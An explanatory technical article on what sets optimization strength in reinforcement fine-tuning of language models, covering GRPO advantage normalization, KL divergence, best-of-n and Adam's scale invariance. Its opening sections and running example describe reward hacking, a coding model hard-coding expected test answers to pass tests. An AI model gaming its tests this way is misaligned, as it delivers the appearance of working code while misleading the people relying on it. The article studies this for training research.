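# What sets the strength of optimization in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

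## What does it mean to optimize a language model harder?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It credits DeepSeek-R1, a later Chinese model, with showing that automatically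 checked rewards can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

A reward nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. A coding model that earns a point whenever its program passes the tests can also earn it with a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward and the quality it stands in for the true reward. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward without delivering the true reward. Concern about it is a large part of why people ask how strongly a training run optimizes its reward.

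Halving every reward in a typical reinforcement fine-tuning run leaves the trained model practically the same, because most current methods divide the rewards by their own spread before using them, which cancels the factor of one half. Some methods skip this division, such as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which removes it on purpose. Even then, changing the scale of the rewards may do little, since Adam, the usual optimizer, is insensitive to the overall scale of what it minimizes, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton noted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

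So the strength of optimization depends mostly on other settings. To compare them, we need to understand what happens in a training run and specify what we mean by "strength", because people use the word for at least three different quantities.

### One training cycle

At each step of a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and in this role it is called a policy. Before training, engineers usually save a frozen copy, called the reference model, so they can measure how much the policy changes.

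Suppose a prompt asks for a function to sort a list of dates. The policy generates a group of eight responses, called rollouts. A test suite gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that pass and 0 to the six that fail. The group's average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout scored 0.75 above average and each failing one 0.25 below. These differences are the simplest form of the advantage, which determines how much weight a rollout gets in the training update and whether the update makes it more or less likely.

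The policy gradient turns advantages into a change of the model's weights. For one rollout, with p the probability that the policy gives to it:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × ∇ log p(rollout)

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes this rollout more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

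Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation of the logarithm, which is short. The goal is to raise the average reward, the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible responses y. Differentiating this sum produces the terms ∇p(y) × r(y). Since ∇p = p × ∇ log p, the gradient equals the average of r(y) × ∇ log p(y) over responses that the policy generates. A batch of rollouts is enough to estimate that average. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the reward, so it works with rewards that have none, such as the result of a test suite.

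Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average gradient. If b is any number that does not depend on the response, the average of b × ∇ log p(y) is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline only reduces noise. Without it, a batch in which every response scored between 8 and 9 would push up the probability of every response in the batch.

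After the update, the policy generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Generating text is slow, so many runs make several updates from one batch of rollouts before collecting the next. After the first of these updates, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. The importance ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, is used to correct for this difference.

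According to Yang and colleagues, two algorithms dominate current pipelines. They differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response, and computes a token's advantage from how much the outcome exceeded the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the company DeepSeek, does not use a second network for this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the rollout. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* calls GRPO the de facto standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

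### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Suppose a coding policy uses a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected test answers, in 1% of its rollouts before training and 50% after. There are several ways to measure this change, and they behave differently enough that all of them are useful.

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), using natural logarithms throughout. Training has raised the shortcut's probability from 1% to 50%, which raises its log-odds from about −4.6 to 0. A second rise of 4.6 would take it from 50% to 99%. Log-odds suit language models because a model computes its token probabilities from raw scores, and adding a fixed amount to one token's score raises that token's log-odds by the same amount, whatever its starting probability.

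KL divergence compares two whole distributions. With p for the trained policy and q for the reference model, it is the average of log(p(y) / q(y)) over responses y that the trained policy generates. For the shortcut:

KL = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.6 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The figure of 1.6 nats assumes that training changed only how often the shortcut appears and left everything else in proportion. Any other change, in tone, length or layout, adds to it, so 1.6 nats is the minimum for a policy whose use of the shortcut has changed this much. The result also depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging over the reference model's responses instead gives about 0.64 nats for the same change.

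KL divergence grows slowly as a behavior approaches certainty. Raising the shortcut's probability from 1% to 100% requires a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, while the log-odds go to infinity. In general, making a behavior certain requires a divergence of at least minus the logarithm of its original probability, so a policy could make a one-in-a-million behavior certain with a divergence of about 14 nats. A KL divergence that looks small can therefore correspond to a drastic change in what a model does.

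Entropy, the average of −log p(y), measures how spread out a single distribution is, without a reference model. For the choice between taking the shortcut and not taking it, entropy is about 0.06 nats when the policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time, because the outcome is nearly certain. It rises to 0.69 nats at 50%, the maximum for two options, and falls back to 0.06 at 99%. So as a behavior goes from rare to dominant, the policy becomes less predictable at first and then more predictable.

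For text, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token of a response, averaged over the responses the policy writes, and it need not be spread evenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. It found that the models diverged meaningfully at only a small subset of token positions, and that the performance gains depended on those positions. Even there, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already candidates. This fits the shortcut example, where a few tokens near the start of the program might determine whether the policy hard-codes an answer. The policy could change its behavior completely while most of its token probabilities stayed the same.

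### Best-of-n as a yardstick

It is hard to have a feel for 1.6 nats. A useful comparison comes from best-of-n sampling, a way to raise the reward with no training at all: generate n responses from the reference model, score them, and keep the best. The responses that survive follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about

log n − (n − 1) / n

To see why, rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere, so u has density 1. The best of n samples has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n.

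| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

By this yardstick the move from 1% to 50% is a little smaller than the effect of picking the best of 16.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although papers had quoted it as exact for years. It is close to the true value when no single response is likely, as with long free-form answers, because n samples will then almost never contain the same response twice. It can be far too high when there are few possible outcomes. In the paper's simplest example, the model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favors 1. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

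The same problem arises with the shortcut if the reward depends only on whether a response contains it. At a starting rate of 1%, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance that at least one contains the shortcut. The formula gives 3.2 nats for n = 69, twice the 1.6 nats that the policy has actually moved. The formula is therefore most accurate for rewards that distinguish finely between responses, and it overstates how far the policy has moved when the reward is pass-or-fail.

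### Three meanings of strength

People who say a run optimizes "harder" may mean the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end, how much each update changes the policy, or the total distance the policy has moved when training stops.

The end point is the easiest of these to treat mathematically. Many methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ reference model), where β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution, in which the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y) / β), where q is the reference model. If the shortcut earns one point more than every alternative, its log-odds rise by 1/β. A β of 0.22 produces the move from 1% to 50%. With β = 1 the shortcut would end at under 3%, and with β = 0.1 at above 99%. Halving r has the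 same effect as doubling β, so the size of the reward matters here unless something rescales it first.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use "optimisation pressure" in this sense. They define it as e^(−α), where α is the weight on a term that keeps the policy random, so less regularization means more pressure. Their decision problems are small enough for a computer to solve to the optimum, so it makes sense to define strength by that optimum. Language model training rarely reaches the optimum, and two runs with the same reward and the same β have the same optimum even if one stops after fifty updates and the other after fifty thousand.

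Engineers watch the change per update to monitor stability. Schulman and colleagues report that one round of PPO, consisting of a batch of fresh data and several passes of updates over it, moved the policy of a simulated hopping robot by about 0.02 nats, averaged over single actions. In a language model, each action is a token, so 0.02 nats at every token of a 500-token response would add up to 10 nats for the response. Researchers do not always say whether the KL figures they publish are per token or per response, and the two can differ by a factor of several hundred.

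Total distance is the meaning closest to the everyday one, and it is usually measured as the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this divergence as the amount of optimization done. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI's researchers could typically train to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same distance.

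According to the same post, "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues explain why. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising the score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal with very little divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a sound measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare methods. A trained policy that is 1.8 nats from its reference model therefore does not necessarily give answers as good as the best of 16 samples.

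These three quantities can change independently. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates makes each update smaller but leaves the total distance roughly unchanged and the end point the same. Adding a KL penalty moves the end point but barely affects the first updates, because the penalty has zero slope at the reference model, where training begins. Halving the rewards before they are normalized changes none of the three.

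### The settings

Six settings do most of the work in determining how far a run takes the policy.

| Setting | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | The size of the step that each update takes in the model's weights |
| Number of updates | How many of those steps the run takes |
| Ratio clipping | Tokens whose importance ratio has already moved far enough in the favored direction; their gradient drops out |
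| Entropy bonus | The spread of the policy's output probabilities, by paying the policy to keep them spread out |
| KL penalty | The distance from the reference model, by charging the policy for it |
| Pretraining data mixed in | The model's predictions on ordinary text, by training on that text alongside the reward |

Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives illustrative ranges for PPO on language models: a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶, two to six passes over each batch of rollouts, clipping once a token's probability has moved by 10 to 20%, and a β of 0.01 to 0.1. Even with β at 0.1, the formula for the end point implies that a one-point advantage would raise the shortcut's probability from 1% to above 99%, if the run lasted long enough and nothing else intervened.

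Many recent runs have no KL penalty. Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as the field has moved from human preferences to automatically checked rewards, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero both to encourage exploration and for simplicity. With β at zero and no entropy bonus or added pretraining data, the end point is a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. How close the policy gets to that point depends on the learning rate, the clipping and when training stops.

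## Why does shrinking every reward leave the update unchanged?

Multiplying every reward by 0.01 makes both a rollout's distance from its group's average and the group's standard deviation 100 times smaller. GRPO's advantage is the first divided by the second, so it stays the same. The optimizer also offsets changes of scale, though less completely.

### The proof

Let a group have rewards r₁, …, rₙ with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of rollout i is

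Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Now replace every reward r with c·r + b, where c is positive. The mean becomes c·μ + b, and the distance of each reward from the mean becomes

(c·rᵢ + b) − (c·μ + b) = c·(rᵢ − μ)

The offset b cancels. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is multiplied by c², and the standard deviation, its square root, becomes c·σ. The new advantage is c·(rᵢ − μ) / (c·σ), which equals Aᵢ.

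The proof requires c to be positive, because a negative c would flip the sign of every advantage and training would then favor the worst responses. It also requires σ to be above zero. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives 0/0. GRPO's convention, as stated in *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is to set every advantage in that group to zero.

In plain GRPO, the rewards affect the weights only through the advantages. Equal advantages give equal updates, and with the same random numbers the policy then generates the same rollouts, so the whole run is identical. The factor doesn't have to stay constant. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), which concerns groups of learning agents, proves that normalized returns stay the same when c and b change every epoch. *SetGRPO* (2026) directly tested frozen groups of responses and found that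 stretching and shifting the rewards produced no systematic change in the updates.

Suppose one rollout in a group of four passes, so the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25, which puts the passing rollout 0.75 above the mean and each failing one 0.25 below it. The squares of these distances average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the passing rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If the rewards are (0.01, 0, 0, 0) instead, the mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

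Some implementations divide the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n. The standard deviation in the example is then 0.5, and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives (n − 1)/√n as the largest possible advantage with this divisor, which is 1.5 for a group of four. For a given group size, changing the divisor multiplies every advantage by the same constant, and the proof works for both divisors.

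### The small constant in the denominator

In practice, software divides by σ + ε, where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use an ε of 10⁻⁴ to train film, book and music recommenders in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Wang reports that the framework used for that paper's agents defaults to 10⁻⁶.

With ε included, the advantage is no longer exactly invariant. Scaling the rewards by c gives

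c·(rᵢ − μ) / (c·σ + ε)

which is the original advantage multiplied by c·σ / (c·σ + ε). The advantage loses about 1% of its size when the spread of the scaled rewards is 100 times ε, and half of it when the spread equals ε. For the group of four with one pass, the passing rollout's advantage is as follows.

| Reward for passing | Advantage with ε = 10⁻⁴ | Advantage with ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
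| 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 0.0001 | 0.52 | 1.69 |
| 0.00001 | 0.07 | 1.41 |

So the constant starts to matter at a pass reward of about 0.01 in one setup and 0.0001 in the other. Both are far below the usual reward of around 1.

As the rewards shrink further, their standard deviation becomes negligible next to ε, and the formula approaches c·(rᵢ − μ)/ε. This is ordinary mean subtraction times a tiny constant, so the method has effectively stopped normalizing. Whether the constant weakens training depends on the optimizer.

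### Pass-or-fail rewards

When a rollout can only pass or fail, the advantages have a simple closed form. Let p be the share of the group that passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so a passing rollout gets

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

and a failing one gets

−p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p / (1 − p))

| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
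|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

These formulas don't depend on the size of the reward. Multiplying rewards of 0 and 1 by c = 2 and adding b = −1 gives rewards of −1 and 1, which have the same advantages. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted response and another 0.9 for a correct answer. If every response in a group is correctly formatted, wrong answers get 0.1 and correct ones get 1.0, ignoring smaller terms for length and language. GRPO's formula would turn these rewards into the same advantages as 0 and 1.

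The update does depend on the pass rate, p. A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* treats this as an automatic step size for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a prompt's average gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The paper justifies the larger steps by proving that the average reward curves less sharply where the variance of the rewards is low, which allows longer steps. The proof assumes a simplified policy with one correct answer per prompt.

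### Group, batch or minibatch

Some methods take the mean or standard deviation from a batch rather than the group. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so it can sample a single response per prompt. Its variant for several responses per prompt subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *Magistral* also subtracts the group's mean, but then normalizes within each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says many PPO implementations also normalize by minibatch and warns that small minibatches give noisy statistics.

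All of these methods cancel a factor that shrinks every reward in the run equally, but they differ when the factor varies between prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses two groups of three rollouts, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, to argue against dividing by the group's standard deviation when a reward measures quality in degrees. The narrow group's rewards are the wide group's multiplied by c = 0.1 and shifted by b = 0.45, so GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of all six rewards, 0.29, gives the wide group −1.72, 0 and +1.72 and the narrow group −0.17, 0 and +0.17, which preserves the tenfold difference in spread.

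| Method | Mean taken over | Standard deviation taken over | What cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group | Group | A separate factor and offset for each prompt |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch | Batch | One factor and one offset for the whole batch |
| REINFORCE++, variant with several responses | Group | Batch | One factor for the batch, a separate offset for each prompt |
| Magistral | Group | Minibatch | One factor for each minibatch, a separate offset for each prompt |

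Whether to cancel a separate factor for each prompt depends on where the factor comes from. Removing it helps if it reflects a reward model that spreads its scores more widely on some topics. Lin and colleagues, however, introduce such a factor on purpose. They train a model to answer questions about several edited versions of the same photo, and they multiply the advantages for each version by a weight that grows when the model also answers the other versions correctly. All rollouts for a version share that weight, and dividing by their own standard deviation would erase it, so Lin and colleagues divide the whole batch by a single number.

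With PPO, the invariance is only approximate at the start of a run. PPO's advantages depend on the predictions of a second network, which shrink with the rewards only after that network has learned the new scale. If its early predictions vary by 0.5 while the rewards are 0 and 0.01, the first advantages consist mostly of prediction error, and normalizing them doesn't remove the error.

Experiments have not settled which statistics work best. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared common training techniques on easy and hard mathematics problems, using base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the group's mean as the baseline, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to easy problems, where the rewards in a group soon become almost identical and dividing by their very small spread produces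 excessively large gradients. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* found the reverse at 1.5 billion parameters, where statistics for each prompt beat both global statistics and no normalization, but it found no significant difference at 7 billion. Mistral also saw no significant difference when it compared minibatch, group and no normalization for Magistral. Li and colleagues trained recommenders with group and batch scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset. Group scaling did better in six and batch scaling in four, mostly by half a point of recall or less.

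Li and colleagues prove that with pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. This is because the standard deviation of a mixed group can only lie between 0.33, when one rollout passes or one fails, and 0.5, when half of them pass. The range is wider for larger groups. In a group of 64, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.12, so the factor can reach about 4. Rewards on a continuous scale have no such limit, because the scores in a group can be arbitrarily close together.

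### Adam cancels a constant factor as well

If a method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, halving the rewards halves the advantages. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that multiplying advantages by a positive constant doesn't change which tokens ratio clipping affects, since clipping depends on the importance ratio and the sign of the advantage. The gradient is therefore exactly half as large and has the same direction.

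Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, the step would also be half as large. Adam behaves differently. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it so that the size of the gradient has little effect on the size of the step. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages: m, of the recent gradients, and v, of their squares. The change in the weight is

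−learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

This ε is a separate constant from the one in the advantage, with a default value of 10⁻⁸. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. Multiplying all gradients by c multiplies m by c and v by c², so √v also changes by a factor of c. If ε is zero, the factor cancels:

c·m / √(c²·v) = m / √v

At the first update, after the correction, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Ignoring ε, a weight therefore moves by exactly the learning rate, whether its gradient is 0.002 or 0.00002. In later updates, the step depends on how consistent the gradients are. The weight moves by almost the full learning rate when they keep the same sign, because m stays close to √v in size, but only a little when they keep changing sign, because m is then small. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) states that the size of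 an SGD update follows the learning rate times the gradient, while the size of an Adam update follows the learning rate alone.

Gao and colleagues relied on this property in their study of reward model overoptimization. They rescaled the reward models' scores after the experiments so they could compare the models, and had to consider whether training on the rescaled scores would have gone differently. They wrote that the rescaling "likely has no impact on RL because Adam is loss scale invariant", while allowing for slight differences due to algorithmic details. They based this on Adam's formula and didn't test it in a separate experiment. The argument suited their setup because almost all their runs had a KL penalty of zero. A penalty with a fixed coefficient would have kept its full size while the reward shrank.

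Adam only removes a factor that all gradients share. It computes each step from the sum of the gradients across prompts, and a prompt with rewards ten times larger contributes ten times as much to that sum. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, demonstrate the same problem in forecasting. They trained a model with SGD on three artificial series whose scales differed by up to a factor of 10, which made the gradients differ by up to a factor of 100. The model learned the largest series 50 times faster than the smallest. Matching the overall size of the gradient did not remove the disparity.

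Dividing a whole batch of advantages by one number therefore adds little to what Adam already does, as long as that number stays roughly constant during the run. This may be part of why Mistral saw no difference between minibatch normalization and none. Dividing each group by its own standard deviation, however, changes the relative weight of the prompts, which Adam cannot do.

### Where Adam's protection fails

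When normalization removes the reward scale from the advantages, Adam receives the same gradients at any reward scale. The limits of Adam's own scale invariance matter in runs without normalization, or when rewards are so small that ε dominates the denominator of the advantage.

Many training setups limit the gradient's norm (its overall length) before applying Adam. Suppose the limit is 1, and most batches produce gradients of norm 0.5 but an occasional one produces 5. The limit cuts the outlier to 1, twice the usual size. If the engineer divides all rewards by 10, the norms become 0.05 and 0.5. Neither reaches the limit, so the outlier enters Adam's averages at ten times the usual size, which may make the run less stable. With very large rewards, every gradient exceeds the limit, so all batches enter the averages with the same norm.

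Adam's own ε matters when gradients are extremely small. In a model with 7 billion weights and a gradient of norm 1, the typical gradient of a single weight is 1/√(7 billion), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than a thousand times the default ε. Dividing the rewards by 100 reduces the typical gradient to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and ε then shortens the step by about 8%. Dividing them by 1,000 shortens it by almost half. For weights with smaller gradients than average, a smaller cut in rewards is enough to shorten the step noticeably.

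Changing the reward scale during the run causes a larger problem. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, show that scaling the gradients leaves Adam's whole trajectory unchanged only if ε is zero and the factor is the same at every step. With the default settings, m reflects roughly the last 10 gradients and v roughly the last 1,000. If the rewards suddenly become ten times smaller, m adjusts within a few dozen updates while v still reflects the old scale. For a steady gradient, the steps are still only about a seventh of their normal size after 700 updates and about 40% after 3,000. If the rewards become ten times larger, the steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 updates. Shortening v's memory reduces both effects.

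Such a change can happen without anyone editing the reward. As a policy improves on easy problems, nearly all rollouts pass in most groups, so the spread of the rewards falls. Liu and colleagues saw it fall rapidly on their easy dataset. Unnormalized advantages shrink along with the spread, and Adam compensates only after a delay. Normalizing by group or batch compensates immediately because it computes new statistics for every batch.

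Plain SGD does not compensate for smaller rewards, so halving the rewards has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model's weights and move toward those that score higher, behave similarly in their basic form. Cho and Han (2026) point out in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that these updates automatically shrink as the differences in reward shrink. They tested what happens when normalization removes this effect, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks, with two pairs of random changes per update. When there are only two values to normalize, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap, unless the values are equal. Accuracy collapsed toward zero for every model and task with normalization, and for none without it.

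## Why can a tiny reward difference act at full strength?

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so rewards that differ by a thousandth can produce advantages as large as those from rewards that differ by a thousand. This matters most when training combines a main reward, such as correctness, with a small secondary one, such as a length penalty. If every rollout in a group earns the same main reward, the secondary reward determines the whole update, however small its coefficient.

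### A fixed amount of signal for each prompt

In GRPO, the squared advantages in a group of n rollouts add up to n, unless the rewards are all identical, in which case every advantage is zero. This follows from the definition of the standard deviation σ. The squared distances of the rewards from their mean add up to nσ², and GRPO divides each of them by σ². Every prompt whose rewards are not all identical therefore gets the same total signal, whether they differ a lot or hardly at all.

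Suppose a correct answer to a math question earns a reward of 1, minus 0.001 for every thousand tokens. The policy generates four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, which earn 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. The mean is 0.9975 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the penalty were a thousand times larger, the rewards would be 0, −1, −2 and −3, but the advantages would be the same.

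An engineer might choose 0.001 so that length only breaks ties. On this prompt, however, the pressure to be brief is as strong as the pressure to be correct in a group with two right and two wrong answers, where the advantages are +1 and −1. The small constant ε in the denominator barely reduces the advantages on this prompt: by 0.1% if ε is 10⁻⁶ and by 8% if it is 10⁻⁴.

Even an accidental difference can act at full strength. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but a quirk in the scoring gives one of them 1.001 instead of 1, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one.

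### Groups with both right and wrong answers

Now suppose the 2,000-token and 3,000-token answers are wrong. The lengths and the penalty stay the same, but the coefficient now matters.

| Penalty per thousand tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1.003 | +0.997 | −0.999 | −1.001 |
| 0.1 | +1.27 | +0.68 | −0.88 | −1.07 |
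| 1 | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0.00 | −0.82 |

With a penalty of 0.001, the short and long correct answers are 0.006 apart. In the all-correct group, answers of the same two lengths were 2.68 apart, more than 400 times as far. With a penalty of 1, the long correct answer scores lower than the wrong answer of 2,000 tokens.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this contrast for a different secondary reward. They train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 competition problems without reference answers. A rollout earns +1 if it agrees with the group's most common answer and −1 if it doesn't. Agreeing rollouts also get an adjustment λ × b, which is never larger than 0.05 and depends on the model's token probabilities along the response. If all rollouts agree, the advantage is

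(bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

where b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of b in the group. The coefficient λ appears only next to ε, so making it ten times smaller has the same effect as making ε ten times larger. With their values of 0.1 and 10⁻⁶, ε/λ is 10⁻⁵, which is negligible unless the values of b are almost identical. If some rollouts disagree, the spread of the main reward dominates the denominator, and λ no longer cancels.

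Gwak and Ritter point out that a unanimous group can also be wrong. The adjustment then trains the policy, at full strength, to prefer some wrong responses over others. In their experiments, the better of two adjustments raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points. Part of that gain could come simply from updating on prompts that would otherwise produce no update. They describe a control that would test this by shuffling the adjustments among the agreeing rollouts, which keeps the same set of advantages but assigns them to responses at random.

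### Tuning a length penalty

Researchers run into this problem most often with length penalties. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the tokens that a reasoning model generates while rechecking an answer it has already reached. A correct response earns 1 − β × L, where L is the number of those tokens, and a wrong one earns 0. The paper shows that β nearly cancels when every response in the group is correct, and warns that this makes the trade-off between accuracy and length harder to calibrate.

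β still mattered over a whole run. After 250 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a β of 0.0002 per token gave 4.0% higher accuracy than a β of 0.0005, and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. This is probably because β keeps its effect in groups with both right and wrong answers. Both penalties were also large compared with the single point for correctness. The average response initially contained about 1,400 redundant tokens, which lowered its reward by 0.28 at the smaller β and 0.7 at the larger.

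Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried several coefficients for an additive length term. In every case the responses shortened rapidly and the task reward deteriorated. They therefore multiply the reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer with a reward of 0 now gains nothing by being short. But when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards still differ only because of length, and normalization expands that difference.

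A milder form of the problem occurs in nearly unanimous groups. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward before any penalty is about 0.94. A correct answer whose penalty is 0.07 above average then falls below the group's mean, and training makes it less likely. Li, Lou and colleagues accept this for unusually long answers but try to protect those of typical length. They choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage, and they discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using 7,923 tokens per answer, while plain GRPO scored 57.1% using 11,079.

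### Very easy and very hard prompts

Even with a single pass-or-fail reward, the division changes how much each prompt contributes. The table gives the average absolute advantage in a group of eight. The last column is for a method described below.

| Passes | Mean subtracted only | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
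| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than they would otherwise have, although evenly split prompts still get the most. In a group of eight, a prompt with one pass or one failure contributes 66% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 44% without the division. In a group of 64 with a single pass, the share rises from 6% to 25%. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, omits the division to avoid this reweighting, which is known as difficulty bias.

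*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that dividing by the standard deviation treats a prompt the model almost never solves the same as one it almost always solves. It divides by the number of correct answers instead, which gives hard prompts the most weight. The reward is 1 for a correct answer close to the shortest one found so far, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and half are short enough to earn 1. GRPO would give advantages of +1 and −1, while dividing by eight gives +0.03 and −0.03.

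They compared the two formulas on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their version shortened answers more clearly than it improved accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it used about 2,900 tokens per answer, against 4,900 for GRPO's advantage, and was 49.8% accurate, against 48.5%. On the 2024 AIME, the hardest of the five, GRPO's advantage scored higher, at 35.4% against 28.8%.

### Noise from a reward model

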